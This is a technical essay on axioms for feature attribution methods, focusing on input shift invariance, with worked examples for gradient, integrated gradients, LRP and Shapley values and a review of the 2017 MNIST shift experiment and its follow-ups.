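# Input shift invariance and other proposed axioms for feature attribution beyond completeness

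## What attribution methods compute and what completeness leaves open

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a score for each feature of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a sentence or an entry on a loan application. The score should measure how much the feature contributed to the output. A bank that has refused a loan could use the scores to find which entries counted against the applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied an attribution method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The scores concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it.

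The model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ with $d$ features into one number, which for a classifier is the score of one class. An attribution method $A(f, x)$ returns a vector of $d$ scores, $A_1$ to $A_d$. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input to compare with $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people blame a cause by imagining what would have happened without it, and that the baseline represents the absence of the cause. They use a black image for vision networks and an all-zero vector for text networks, and they advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero. The baseline rule is the procedure that picks the baseline, such as "all zeros" or "the mean of the training data".

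The question "How much did this feature contribute?" is ambiguous. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. Suppose the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The second has the higher rate of return, 10 against 1.05, so an extra dollar is better invested there. Yet the first produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, and the second only 10,000. Both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the rates a local attribution and the shares of the total a global one, and they argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want the shares.

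### Seven methods

Some of the methods below use only the behavior of $f$ near $x$, some compare $x$ with a baseline, and some work backwards through the layers of a network. One of them, guided backpropagation, is defined using the ReLU, a common network unit that outputs its input $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

- Gradient: $A_i = \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. This is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone moves slightly away from its present value.
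- Gradient times input: $A_i = x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. The partial derivative for each feature is now multiplied by the feature's value, which turns the rates of the investment example into shares.
- Integrated gradients (IG): $A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x\big)\, d\alpha$, where $\partial_i f$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
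- SmoothGrad: $A_i = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\partial f(x + \epsilon)/\partial x_i]$. The score is the average gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise $\epsilon$ added (some versions average absolute values).
- Guided backpropagation: at each ReLU, $R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}}$ if $z > 0$ and $R_{\text{out}} > 0$, and otherwise $R_{\text{in}} = 0$. The method runs the usual backward computation of the gradient, but at each ReLU it lets the signal $R_{\text{out}}$ from the layer above through only if the unit was active and the signal is positive.
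- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in its epsilon rule: $r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}x_k + b_j \pm \epsilon}\, r_j$. Starting from $f(x)$ at the output, each unit $j$ shares its relevance $r_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its input; $w$ stands for the weights, $b_j$ for the constant or "bias" that the unit adds, and $\epsilon$ for a tiny number, with the sign of the rest of the denominator, that prevents division by zero.
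- Shapley value with a fixed baseline: $A_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,[f(x_{S \cup i}; x') - f(x_S; x')]$. Here $S$ runs over all sets of features without $i$, and $f(x_S; x')$ is the output when the features in $S$ take their values from $x$ and the rest take theirs from $x'$, so the score is the average change in output on switching feature $i$ from baseline to input, over all orders in which one could switch the features one by one.

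Some of these methods agree on simple models. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule gives exactly gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. On a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient times input, IG, LRP and the Shapley value all agree. These four can disagree once the model is nonlinear, as deep networks are.

### The requirements of 2017

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a deep network. If the highest scores in a picture of a butterfly fall on the leaf underneath it, the method may be wrong, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies. Deleting the top-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output drops doesn't settle the question, because the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output could drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment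 that separated a method's faults from those of the model or the altered data, so they wrote down properties that a good method should have and checked the methods against those.

*Completeness* is the best known. It requires the scores to add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} A_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness is also called summation to delta, efficiency or local accuracy. It gives the scores the same unit as the model's output. If a model sets an insurance premium in dollars, the scores are in dollars and add up to the difference from the baseline premium. IG satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the line from $x'$ to $x$, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each partial derivative times $x_i - x'_i$. Integrating that rate gives the total change in output, and integrating it term by term gives the scores, so the scores sum to the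 total change.

*Sensitivity* has two parts. Part (a) requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero score. The gradient fails this on a small network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. With baseline 0 and input 2, the feature changes the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. IG averages the slope between 0 and 2, which is 1 on half of that interval and 0 on the other half, and returns $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. Guided backpropagation violates part (a) for much the same reason as the gradient, because a ReLU that is off at the input blocks the backward signal. Part (b) requires that a feature on which $f$ does not depend receives a score of zero.

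*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. Training can reach the same function with quite different parameter values, and Sundararajan and colleagues see no reason for credit to depend on which values it reached. Gradients pass without effort, since the derivative of a function is a property of the function. LRP is a harder case. The two networks

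$$\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

give the same output for every input, and at $(3, 1)$ that output is 1. Take first a version of LRP that leaves the bias out of the denominator, so that the features absorb all the relevance. In the first network the last unit receives 3 and −1 from below, and the output of 1 splits into $3/2$ and $-1/2$. In the second it receives 2 and −1, and the split is 2 and −1. The function is the same and the scores are not. The epsilon rule as written in the list, with the bias in the denominator, gives $(3, -1)$ for both networks, but those scores add up to 2, because the biases have kept a share of −1. This probably explains a contradiction in the literature: Sundararajan and colleagues name LRP as a method that violates implementation invariance, while a recent survey,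 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists it as invariant under its standard rules. IG with a zero baseline gives $(3/2, -1/2)$ for both networks and is complete as well.

*Linearity* requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models, $af_1 + bf_2$, equal the same weighted sum of the scores for each model. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the natural use case of an ensemble whose models vote, where the explanation of the joint vote should be the weighted sum of the explanations of the individual votes.

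Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the model's output, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a model that depends only on $x_1 + x_2$. The *symmetry* axiom requires such features to receive equal scores whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

### How little completeness fixes

Completeness gives one equation for $d$ scores, so $d - 1$ of them can be chosen freely. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, that is 9,999 of the 10,000 scores. A rule that gives the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$ to feature 1 and zero to every other feature is complete for every model, input and baseline, yet it would attribute every image's classification to the top-left pixel. Only sensitivity and symmetry exclude this rule. It satisfies implementation invariance and linearity because $f(x) - f(x')$ depends on the model only through the function $f$ and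 is linear in $f$.

The same rule shows that completeness does not by itself imply sensitivity (a), although Sundararajan and colleagues write that it does, and Sarpong and Commey repeat the claim. The argument is that if only feature 2 differs between input and baseline, feature 2 must receive the whole difference in output. That follows only if unchanged features score zero, which completeness does not require. IG does satisfy sensitivity (a), because its factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives unchanged features a score of zero.

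Nor does completeness restrict the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the straight line passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on the line, so

$$A_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and $A_2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ by the same calculation. The scores $(1/2, 1/2)$ add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$. Now move the baseline to $(1, 0)$. The first feature does not change along the line, so its score is 0. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which stays at 1 all the way, so the second feature scores 1. The scores $(0, 1)$ add up to $f(1,1) - f(1,0)$, which is again 1. The Shapley value gives the same pair of answers. (Gradient times input, which uses no baseline, gives $(1, 1)$, a total of 2.)

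Sarpong and Commey conclude that both answers are valid, each for its own comparison. The baseline $(0, 0)$ is used to measure what the two features did together, starting from nothing, while $(1, 0)$ is used to measure what the second added once the first was in place. That is reasonable, but it means that interpreting the scores depends heavily on knowing the baseline. Someone who sees only the scores $(0, 1)$ will think that the first feature had nothing to do with the output, which is false for a product.

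IG and the Shapley value both satisfy every requirement on the 2017 list, but they can give different attributions even with the same baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares them on $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline, where the attributions sum to 216. IG gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, the same five-to-one ratio as the feature values. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two orders in which they can be switched on. If $x_1$ goes first, it adds 125 and $x_2$ then adds 91. If $x_2$ goes first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ then adds 215. The averages are 170 for $x_1$ and 46 for $x_2$.

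Attributions can differ by much more than that. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $(1, 0)$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, because switching on either feature alone leaves the minimum at zero, and whichever is switched on second is credited with the whole increase of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference between these two results is "somewhat subjective". Adding further requirements can provably leave a single method, but the case for that method then depends on whether one accepts those requirements.

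### What "axiom" means here

In this literature, an axiom is a requirement that somebody proposes, not a self-evident truth. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the word as "desirable characteristics", although they also write that every attribution method must satisfy two of their axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the approach as stipulating properties, which is more accurate. Sundararajan and Najmi regard completeness as part of the framing of the attribution problem. Accepting it means deciding that the task is to divide up $f(x) - f(x')$. An investor who only wants to know where to put the next dollar doesn't need to divide up that difference, so it isn't a flaw in the gradient that its scores don't add up to it.

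Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) reject most of the proposed axioms, arguing in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that they are "often too restrictive". They prove a result for smooth models and methods that satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity and whose scores change little when $f$ changes little. Any such method must return the gradient times $x - x'$ plus a remainder, and the curvature of $f$ limits the size of that remainder. This leaves hardly any choice of method when the model is nearly linear but a good deal when it is strongly curved, so their objection is weaker for the models that most need explaining.

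Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build up the scores from those of simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version with two features between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the second feature then scores $1/2$ at every input, although the model does not depend on it. Many people would take that as a good argument for sensitivity (b). Each of the other axioms also has to be justified by showing what goes wrong without it.

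Three later proposals go beyond the 2017 list. Input shift invariance requires the scores to stay the same after adding a constant vector to every input and adjusting the model to cancel it. It is one case of input invariance, which *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes as the requirement that scores respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. Continuity requires the change in the scores to approach zero as the change in the input approaches zero. Parameter dependence requires the scores to change after destroying or replacing what the model has learned.

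## Input shift invariance: the requirement and the methods that break it

A database of houses can record a year of construction as 1987 or as 87, counting from 1900. A programmer can adapt a price model built for the shorter form to accept the longer one by subtracting 1900 from each year. Similarly, image software can store brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argued that attribution scores should not depend on such choices, and found that the scores of several popular methods do.

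Let $m$ be a vector with one entry per feature. Adding $m$ to every input gives a new encoding, in which $x$ becomes $x + m$. The model that belongs to the new encoding is

$$f_m(u) = f(u - m),$$

which subtracts $m$ and then applies the old model, so that $f_m(x + m) = f(x)$ for every $x$. Input shift invariance requires

$$A(f_m,\, x + m) = A(f,\, x)$$

for every model, input and shift. The shift is constant in the sense that every input receives the same $m$. The entries of $m$ may differ from one feature to the next, and some of the results below depend on that.

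For a method that uses a baseline, the requirement applies to the method together with its baseline rule. Under the rule "all zeros", the baseline is the zero vector in both encodings, although the data have moved. (Whether the baseline ought to move with the data is a separate dispute.)

Kindermans and colleagues call a method unreliable when its explanations change with factors that don't affect the prediction. They derive a broader requirement from this, input invariance, and test it only for constant shifts.

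### How a bias cancels the shift

In a neural network, the conversion from $f$ to $f_m$ needs no extra subtraction step, because the biases of the first layer can absorb it. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes $z = w^\top x + b$ before its nonlinearity. Replace the bias with

$$b_m = b - w^\top m.$$

On the shifted input, the unit then computes

$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b,$$

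which is the old value of $z$. Every first-layer unit therefore has the same activation as before, so every later layer does too, and the output is unchanged. All the weights stay as they were.

The gradient is also unchanged. Subtracting a constant has slope 1, so by the chain rule $\partial f_m(u)/\partial u_i$ at $u = x + m$ equals $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at $x$. A small change in brightness therefore has the same effect on the output whichever scale the software uses.

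The two networks compute different functions, though. They usually return different outputs for the same vector, and they agree only when each receives its own encoding of the input. Implementation invariance covers only networks with equal outputs on every vector, so it does not apply to this pair. A method such as IG can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still break shift invariance.

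Calculating the second network from the first, instead of training it, rules out differences in scores that come only from retraining. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), a study of attacks that try to recover training data from a network, makes the same change of bias to a network for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The paper justifies this by claiming that retraining on the shifted data, from a correspondingly shifted starting point, would lead to the same network. That is doubtful for ordinary gradient descent, because the training step for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value it multiplies, and the shift has changed that value. A network trained afresh on the scale from −1 to 0 would probably end up with somewhat different weights, and its scores could differ for that reason alone.

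The cancellation is exact for a fully connected layer, in which each unit has its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer slides each small filter across the image and uses the same bias at every position. Changing that bias can cancel a shift that is equal at all pixels (apart from an error at the edges if the layer pads the image with zeros), but it can't in general cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. For a varying shift, $u - m$ has to be computed before the first layer. The definition of $f_m$ covers both cases.

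### Changing pixel values and moving objects

Shifting the values of an image is different from moving an object across it. In a strip of four pixels with values $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, adding 1 to every value gives $(1, 1, 2, 1)$, and the bright pixel stays in third place. Moving the bright pixel one place to the right gives $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. Input shift invariance requires the scores to stay the same after the first change, once the model has been adjusted to cancel it. After the second change, the model stays the same, and one would want the high score to move with the bright pixel if the model treats the two positions alike. This second property is usually called equivariance.

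A method can be invariant to a constant shift of the input values without its attributions moving when the image moves. The gradient is unchanged by every constant shift of the values, but in a fully connected network its pattern need not follow a digit that has moved. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Tjoa and Guan, 2019) conflates the two properties. It illustrates input invariance with an image that moves sideways and a highlighted region that moves with it, then cites the 2017 results on $x \to x + c$ as a study of the same property.

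*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) uses separate metrics for invariance and equivariance. It finds only a weak correlation between its equivariance metric and a common measure of how much the scores change under small input perturbations. A good result on one of these tests is therefore poor evidence about another, and none of them can substitute for the cancelled-shift test.

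### The shift in a model with two features

A single ReLU unit is enough to show which methods break the requirement. Let

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

and take the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 2. Shift the first feature by 1, so that $m = (1, 0)$. The input becomes $(2, 1)$ and the bias becomes $-1 - 2 = -3$, which gives

$$f_m(u) = \max(0,\; 2u_1 + u_2 - 3).$$

At $(2, 1)$ the output is again 2.

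The gradient is $(2, 1)$ in both encodings. Gradient times input multiplies it by $(1, 1)$ in the first encoding and by $(2, 1)$ in the second, so the scores go from $(2, 1)$ to $(4, 1)$. In general, a shift changes the score of feature $i$ under this method by exactly

$$m_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Only a feature with zero gradient or zero shift keeps its score.

Next take IG with a zero baseline. In the first encoding the straight line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the unit computes $3\alpha - 1$ before its nonlinearity. The unit is off until $\alpha = 1/3$ and on for the remaining two thirds of the line, so the average gradient is $\tfrac{2}{3}(2, 1)$, and the scores are $(4/3, 2/3)$. In the second encoding the line runs through $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, and the unit computes $5\alpha - 3$. It is now on only from $\alpha = 3/5$, the average gradient is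 $\tfrac{2}{5}(2, 1)$, and the scores are

$$\left(2 \cdot \tfrac{4}{5},\; 1 \cdot \tfrac{2}{5}\right) = (1.6,\; 0.4).$$

Both pairs of scores add up to 2, and the output at the zero baseline is 0 in both encodings, so completeness holds in both. But the first feature's share of the total rises from two thirds to four fifths, a change you can't detect by checking the sum of the scores.

The scores change because the zero vector in the new encoding represents the same point as $(-1, 0)$ in the old one. For any model, zero-baseline IG after a shift by $m$ gives the same scores as IG before the shift with the baseline $-m$. A user who changes the encoding but keeps the baseline at zero has therefore changed the comparison without noticing. If the baseline moves to $(1, 0)$ along with the data, the scores return to $(4/3, 2/3)$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists a property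 of this kind, affine scale invariance, in which input and baseline shift together.

Both versions of LRP from the previous section break the requirement. With the bias in the denominator, the epsilon rule on this unit is the same as gradient times input, so the scores change from $(2, 1)$ to $(4, 1)$. Without the bias, the unit's output of 2 is split in proportion to $w_i x_i$. The ratio is 2 to 1 in the first encoding and 4 to 1 in the second, so the scores change from $(4/3, 2/3)$ to $(1.6, 0.4)$, matching zero-baseline IG in both cases.

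A shift in the other direction has a larger effect. With $m = (-1, 0)$, the input becomes $(0, 1)$ and the bias becomes $+1$. The first feature is now 0, so every method that multiplies by the feature's value assigns it zero attribution.

| Method | Original encoding | After $m = (1, 0)$ | After $m = (-1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
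| IG, zero baseline | (4/3, 2/3) | (1.6, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | (3/2, 1/2) | (3/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |

Every method in the table except the gradient gives the first feature the higher score in the original encoding and a score of zero in the last column, although the output is 2 throughout. The zero-baseline IG scores in that column add up to 1, not 2, but they still satisfy completeness because the model's output at the zero vector is 1 in that encoding.

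The Shapley values happen to stay the same under the first shift. With the first feature switched off, the unit's output is zero in both encodings, so the calculation uses the same four outputs each time. The values do change under the second shift, so a method can pass a test with one shift and still break the requirement, which applies to all shifts.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their first network takes brightness values between 0 and 1. They describe it as convolutional, but their specification is for a fully connected perceptron with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each. They trained it for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent. For the second network, they shifted every pixel by −1, which gives values between −1 and 0, and changed the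 first-layer biases to match. Because the network is fully connected, the bias change cancels the shift exactly. The two networks therefore give equal outputs on every image, and both classify 98.3% of the images correctly. Kindermans and colleagues then computed heatmaps of the scores for the same digit on both networks and compared them.

They repeated the comparison with two shifts that vary across the image, one a checkerboard and the other a drawing of a cat. The table gives the results for the methods of the previous section and for PatternNet and PatternAttribution. These last two methods, developed by some of the same researchers, estimate from the data which input patterns drive each unit.

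| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Checkerboard and cat shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | unchanged | not shown |
| Guided backpropagation | unchanged | not shown |
| PatternNet | unchanged | not shown |
| Gradient times input | changed | changed |
| IG, zero baseline | changed | changed |
| IG, black baseline | unchanged | changed |
| LRP | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | unchanged | unchanged |

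The gradient and guided backpropagation must pass for every shift, not just the one in the experiment. Both depend only on the weights and on which units are active, and these are the same in the two networks. Kindermans and colleagues add that the gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet would all fail a comparison of networks with different weights, even if those networks agreed on every input. This warning is fair for guided backpropagation but wrong for the gradient, which satisfies implementation invariance.

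Satisfying input shift invariance does not by itself show that an attribution method is good. A rule that gives every image the same fixed scores would also satisfy it. Guided backpropagation satisfies it too, but does badly in tests that randomise the network's weights, like those in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018).

Gradient times input fails the requirement, as an example with MNIST digits, which are white on black, illustrates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background has the value 0 and therefore a score of 0, so all the nonzero scores lie on the strokes of the digit. On a scale from −1 to 0, the fully white pixels have a score of 0 and the background receives minus its gradient, so the shift moves the scores from the digit to its surroundings. Kindermans and colleagues object to the multiplication partly because it restricts the scores, without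 justification, to pixels whose value isn't zero.

They tested IG with two baseline rules. The "all zeros" baseline is a black image on the first scale and a white image on the second, so IG compares the same digit with opposite images. The "black image" rule fills the baseline with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 on the first scale and −1 on the second. This baseline shifts with the data, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same and the heatmaps are identical.

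The black baseline also fails under the checkerboard shift. The rule gives every pixel of the baseline the same value, so the baseline can adjust to a shift that is equal everywhere but not to one that raises some pixels more than others. The shift $m = (1, 0)$ in the two-feature model is a small example. If the smallest value of each feature was 0 before the shift, the smallest value in the whole dataset is still 0 afterwards, so the black baseline stays at $(0, 0)$ and IG gives $(1.6, 0.4)$, as it did with the zero baseline. In the MNIST experiment, the squares of the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of gradient times input, LRP, and IG with either baseline.

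Kindermans and colleagues treat LRP as a case of deep Taylor decomposition, a method that works backwards through the layers and measures each unit's input against a root point $x_0$, which is its name for a baseline. The relevance $r$ of a unit spreads to the inputs of that unit by the rule

$$\frac{w \odot (x - x_0)}{w^\top x}\; r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. LRP sets $x_0 = 0$, and the rule then depends directly on the values of $x$, which the shift has changed.

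PatternAttribution sets the root point to $x_0 = x - a\,w^\top x$ instead. Inserting this into the rule cancels $w^\top x$ and leaves $w \odot a$ times the relevance, in which $x$ no longer appears. The vector $a$ is the direction in which the input varies together with the unit's output $y$. For a linear unit it is

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, y]}{w^\top \operatorname{cov}[x, y]}.$$

Adding a constant to all the data moves the mean by the same constant, so deviations from the mean, and therefore covariances and $a$, stay the same. For example, treat the two-feature unit as linear and suppose its features are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. Their covariances with $2x_1 + x_2$ are 2 and 4, which gives $a = (1/4, 1/2)$ and $w \odot a = (1/2, 1/2)$. The output of 2 splits into $(1, 1)$ in every encoding.

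This protection is less complete than the paper claims, because the printed formula for a unit followed by a ReLU is not shift invariant if taken literally. It replaces the covariance with $E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]$, where $E_+$ is the average over the cases with positive $y$, but $E[y]$ is the average over all cases. Shifting the input by $m$ changes that expression by $m\,(E_+[y] - E[y])$, which is zero only if $y$ is always positive. Using $E_+[y]$ in place of $E[y]$ would fix this. The reported heatmaps were identical, so perhaps the code differed from the formula, or both networks used patterns estimated once on the original data.

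SmoothGrad can average the scores of any of these methods, not just the gradient. The shift doesn't affect the noise, so SmoothGrad passes exactly when the underlying method does. In the experiment with the shift of −1, it passed when applied to guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and IG with the black baseline, and failed when applied to gradient times input, LRP and IG with the zero baseline.

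### The drawn cat

The cat shows that someone can choose the shift so as to produce a chosen explanation. Suppose that $\hat{s}$ is the picture the heatmap should show for a particular image $\hat{x}$. Set

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f(\hat{x})/\partial x} - \hat{x},$$

dividing entry by entry. The shifted image is then $\hat{x} + m = \hat{s} \,/\, (\partial f(\hat{x})/\partial x)$. Multiplying this by the gradient, which the shift leaves alone, gives exactly $\hat{s}$.

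Suppose someone wants the scores $(0, 5)$ for the input $(1, 1)$ in the two-feature model. The formula gives $m = (0/2,\, 5/1) - (1, 1) = (-1, 4)$. The shifted input is $(0, 5)$, the new bias is $-1 - (-2 + 4) = -3$, and the output is $5 - 3 = 2$ as before. Gradient times input now returns $(0, 5)$. The same formula can produce any other pair of scores, as long as neither partial derivative is zero.

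Dividing by a small gradient produces a very large shift, and the shifted image would no longer look like a digit, so Kindermans and colleagues clipped each entry of $m$ to the range from −0.3 to 0.3. The digit stays visible, and the heatmap shows a mixture of the original scores and the cat instead of only the cat, as it would without clipping. In the two-feature model, the same clipping turns $m$ into $(-0.3, 0.3)$ and the scores into $(1.4, 1.3)$, which is part of the way from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 5)$.

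The shift was designed for gradient times input, but the cat also appeared in the heatmaps of LRP and of IG with both baselines. It did not appear in PatternAttribution's heatmap. Gradient times input, LRP and IG all multiply a term by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline that doesn't follow the shift, so the shift affects their scores.

This attack has limits. The attacker must control both the input encoding and the network's biases, and the user must apply the attribution method without undoing the shift. The formula also tailors $m$ to one image. On another image, the same $m$ adds $m_i$ times that image's gradient to the gradient-times-input scores, so the cat can come out distorted. Kindermans and colleagues concede that a person looking at the heatmap would notice a cat. They worry more about audio and language, where nobody could spot a distortion by looking, and about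 distortions that arise by accident. Normalising the data before attribution to counter the particular shift would fix many of the methods, but they point out that it would not counter other transformations.

### How far the evidence reaches

The experiment tested one kind of transformation on one small network and one dataset of digits. The results are heatmaps for readers to compare by eye, with no number for how much the scores changed. The paper also includes images from a larger network, VGG16 on ImageNet photographs, but these only compare baselines on an unshifted model.

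This hardly matters for the failures. The requirement covers every model and every shift, so one counterexample is enough to show that a method fails it. The two-feature model provides one for gradient times input, zero-baseline IG, LRP and the Shapley value with a zero baseline. The derivation shows that the gradient and guided backpropagation pass, so those results don't depend on heatmaps either. The experiment can't show how much an ordinary change of encoding alters the attribution scores for a large model in use, or whether it changes the ranking of the top features.

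In the 2017 experiment, the gradient passed the input invariance test and IG with a zero baseline failed it. Later accounts have sometimes reversed these findings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, cite the 2017 paper for the claim that plain gradient methods do not satisfy input invariance, then present IG as a method believed to address this and other weaknesses.

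The test has become a standard tool. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a version that shifts the inputs, adjusts the model's bias and checks whether the scores stayed the same. Its documentation mistakenly introduces this as a test of completeness. The default shift is −1, the value from the MNIST experiment, and the toolkit supports only shifts that are equal for all features, so it can't reproduce the checkerboard or the cat, and IG with the black baseline would pass. The documentation lists images, tables and time series as suitable data, but not text. In a catalogue of evaluation metrics, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, suggests measuring how similar the explanations are before and after the shift. That would supply the missing figures, and DFKI adds that the test could extend to other kinds of explanation that have a suitable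 similarity measure.

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) measures how stable attribution scores are in larger vision models when the input changes, keeping only the cases in which the prediction stays the same. Even in those cases, a lot can change inside the network, and the scores may be right to reflect it. The test for input shift invariance instead adjusts the first-layer biases to cancel the shift exactly, so only the inputs and those biases change.

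*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) is closer in spirit to the 2017 test, which it cites, but it changes the parameters instead of the inputs. In the attention layers of a language model, the output depends on the product of two sets of weights, the queries and the keys, so multiplying one by $c$ and the other by $1/c$ changes no prediction. It changes the gradients with respect to those weights, however, and engineers use these gradients to decide which attention heads, the parallel units of such a layer, to remove. In 66 audits of language classifiers, the median overlap between the three highest-ranked heads before and after rescaling was one in three. The audits also covered two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters. These scores are for parts of the network, not input features, and Kim notes that rescaling doesn't affect gradients with respect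 to the input.

Searches found no replication of the 2017 experiment, and no test from 2025 or 2026 that shifts the inputs of a large vision or language model and cancels the shift. Such a test would be simple to set up on text. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, so one could add the same $m$ to every vector and subtract it again before the first layer. If a word's score is the sum of gradient times input over the entries of its vector, the shift changes that score by the dot product of $m$ with the word's gradient. The gradient differs from word to word, so a suitable $m$ could change the ranking of the words. The all-zero vector that Sundararajan and colleagues use as a baseline for text would also represent a different point after the shift.

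## Should the baseline move with the data? Objections to shift invariance, and the case of changed units

Kindermans and colleagues conclude from their experiment that gradient times input, zero-baseline IG and similar methods are unreliable. Their argument has three premises:

- The original network and the adjusted network make the same predictions.
- The choice between the two encodings is arbitrary.
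- Attribution scores should reflect only what affects the prediction.

If all three premises hold, the scores should be the same in both encodings. Each premise is nearly true but needs a correction, and the corrected premises count against the all-zeros baseline rule more than against IG.

### The three premises

Kindermans and colleagues say they compare "two networks with an identical f(x)". This is accurate only if $x$ stands for a picture rather than a vector. The two networks are different functions of the vector, so implementation invariance doesn't apply to them.

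The argument can be repaired by looking at the whole process from photograph to prediction. Let $e(p)$ be the vector that encodes a photograph $p$. In the new encoding the same photograph becomes $e(p) + m$, and

$$f_m(e(p) + m) = f(e(p))$$

for every photograph. The encoding and the network together compute one function of photographs, whichever encoding the software uses. Someone who accepts implementation invariance for networks has good reason to accept it for this larger function too, and it then requires equal scores.

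But on this reading the baseline must also be a photograph, and the all-zeros baseline in the 2017 experiment was a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. IG would usually give different scores with black and white baselines even on a single network with a single encoding, so a difference between the two heatmaps is not evidence that IG misdescribes either network.

The premise that the encoding is arbitrary holds more clearly for some features than for others. Zero degrees Celsius is a convention, but zero missed payments on a loan application is a fact about the applicant, as is zero dollars in an investment. Gradient times input gave sensible shares in the investment example of Ancona and colleagues because zero meant that the investor had put nothing in. If every sum were recorded with 1,000 dollars added, the zero vector would stand for a debt of 1,000 dollars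 in each investment, which would be a poor baseline. So if zero has a meaning, the baseline should keep that meaning and change its numerical value with the encoding. If zero has no meaning, there was no reason to choose it, so neither case supports using all zeros whatever the encoding.

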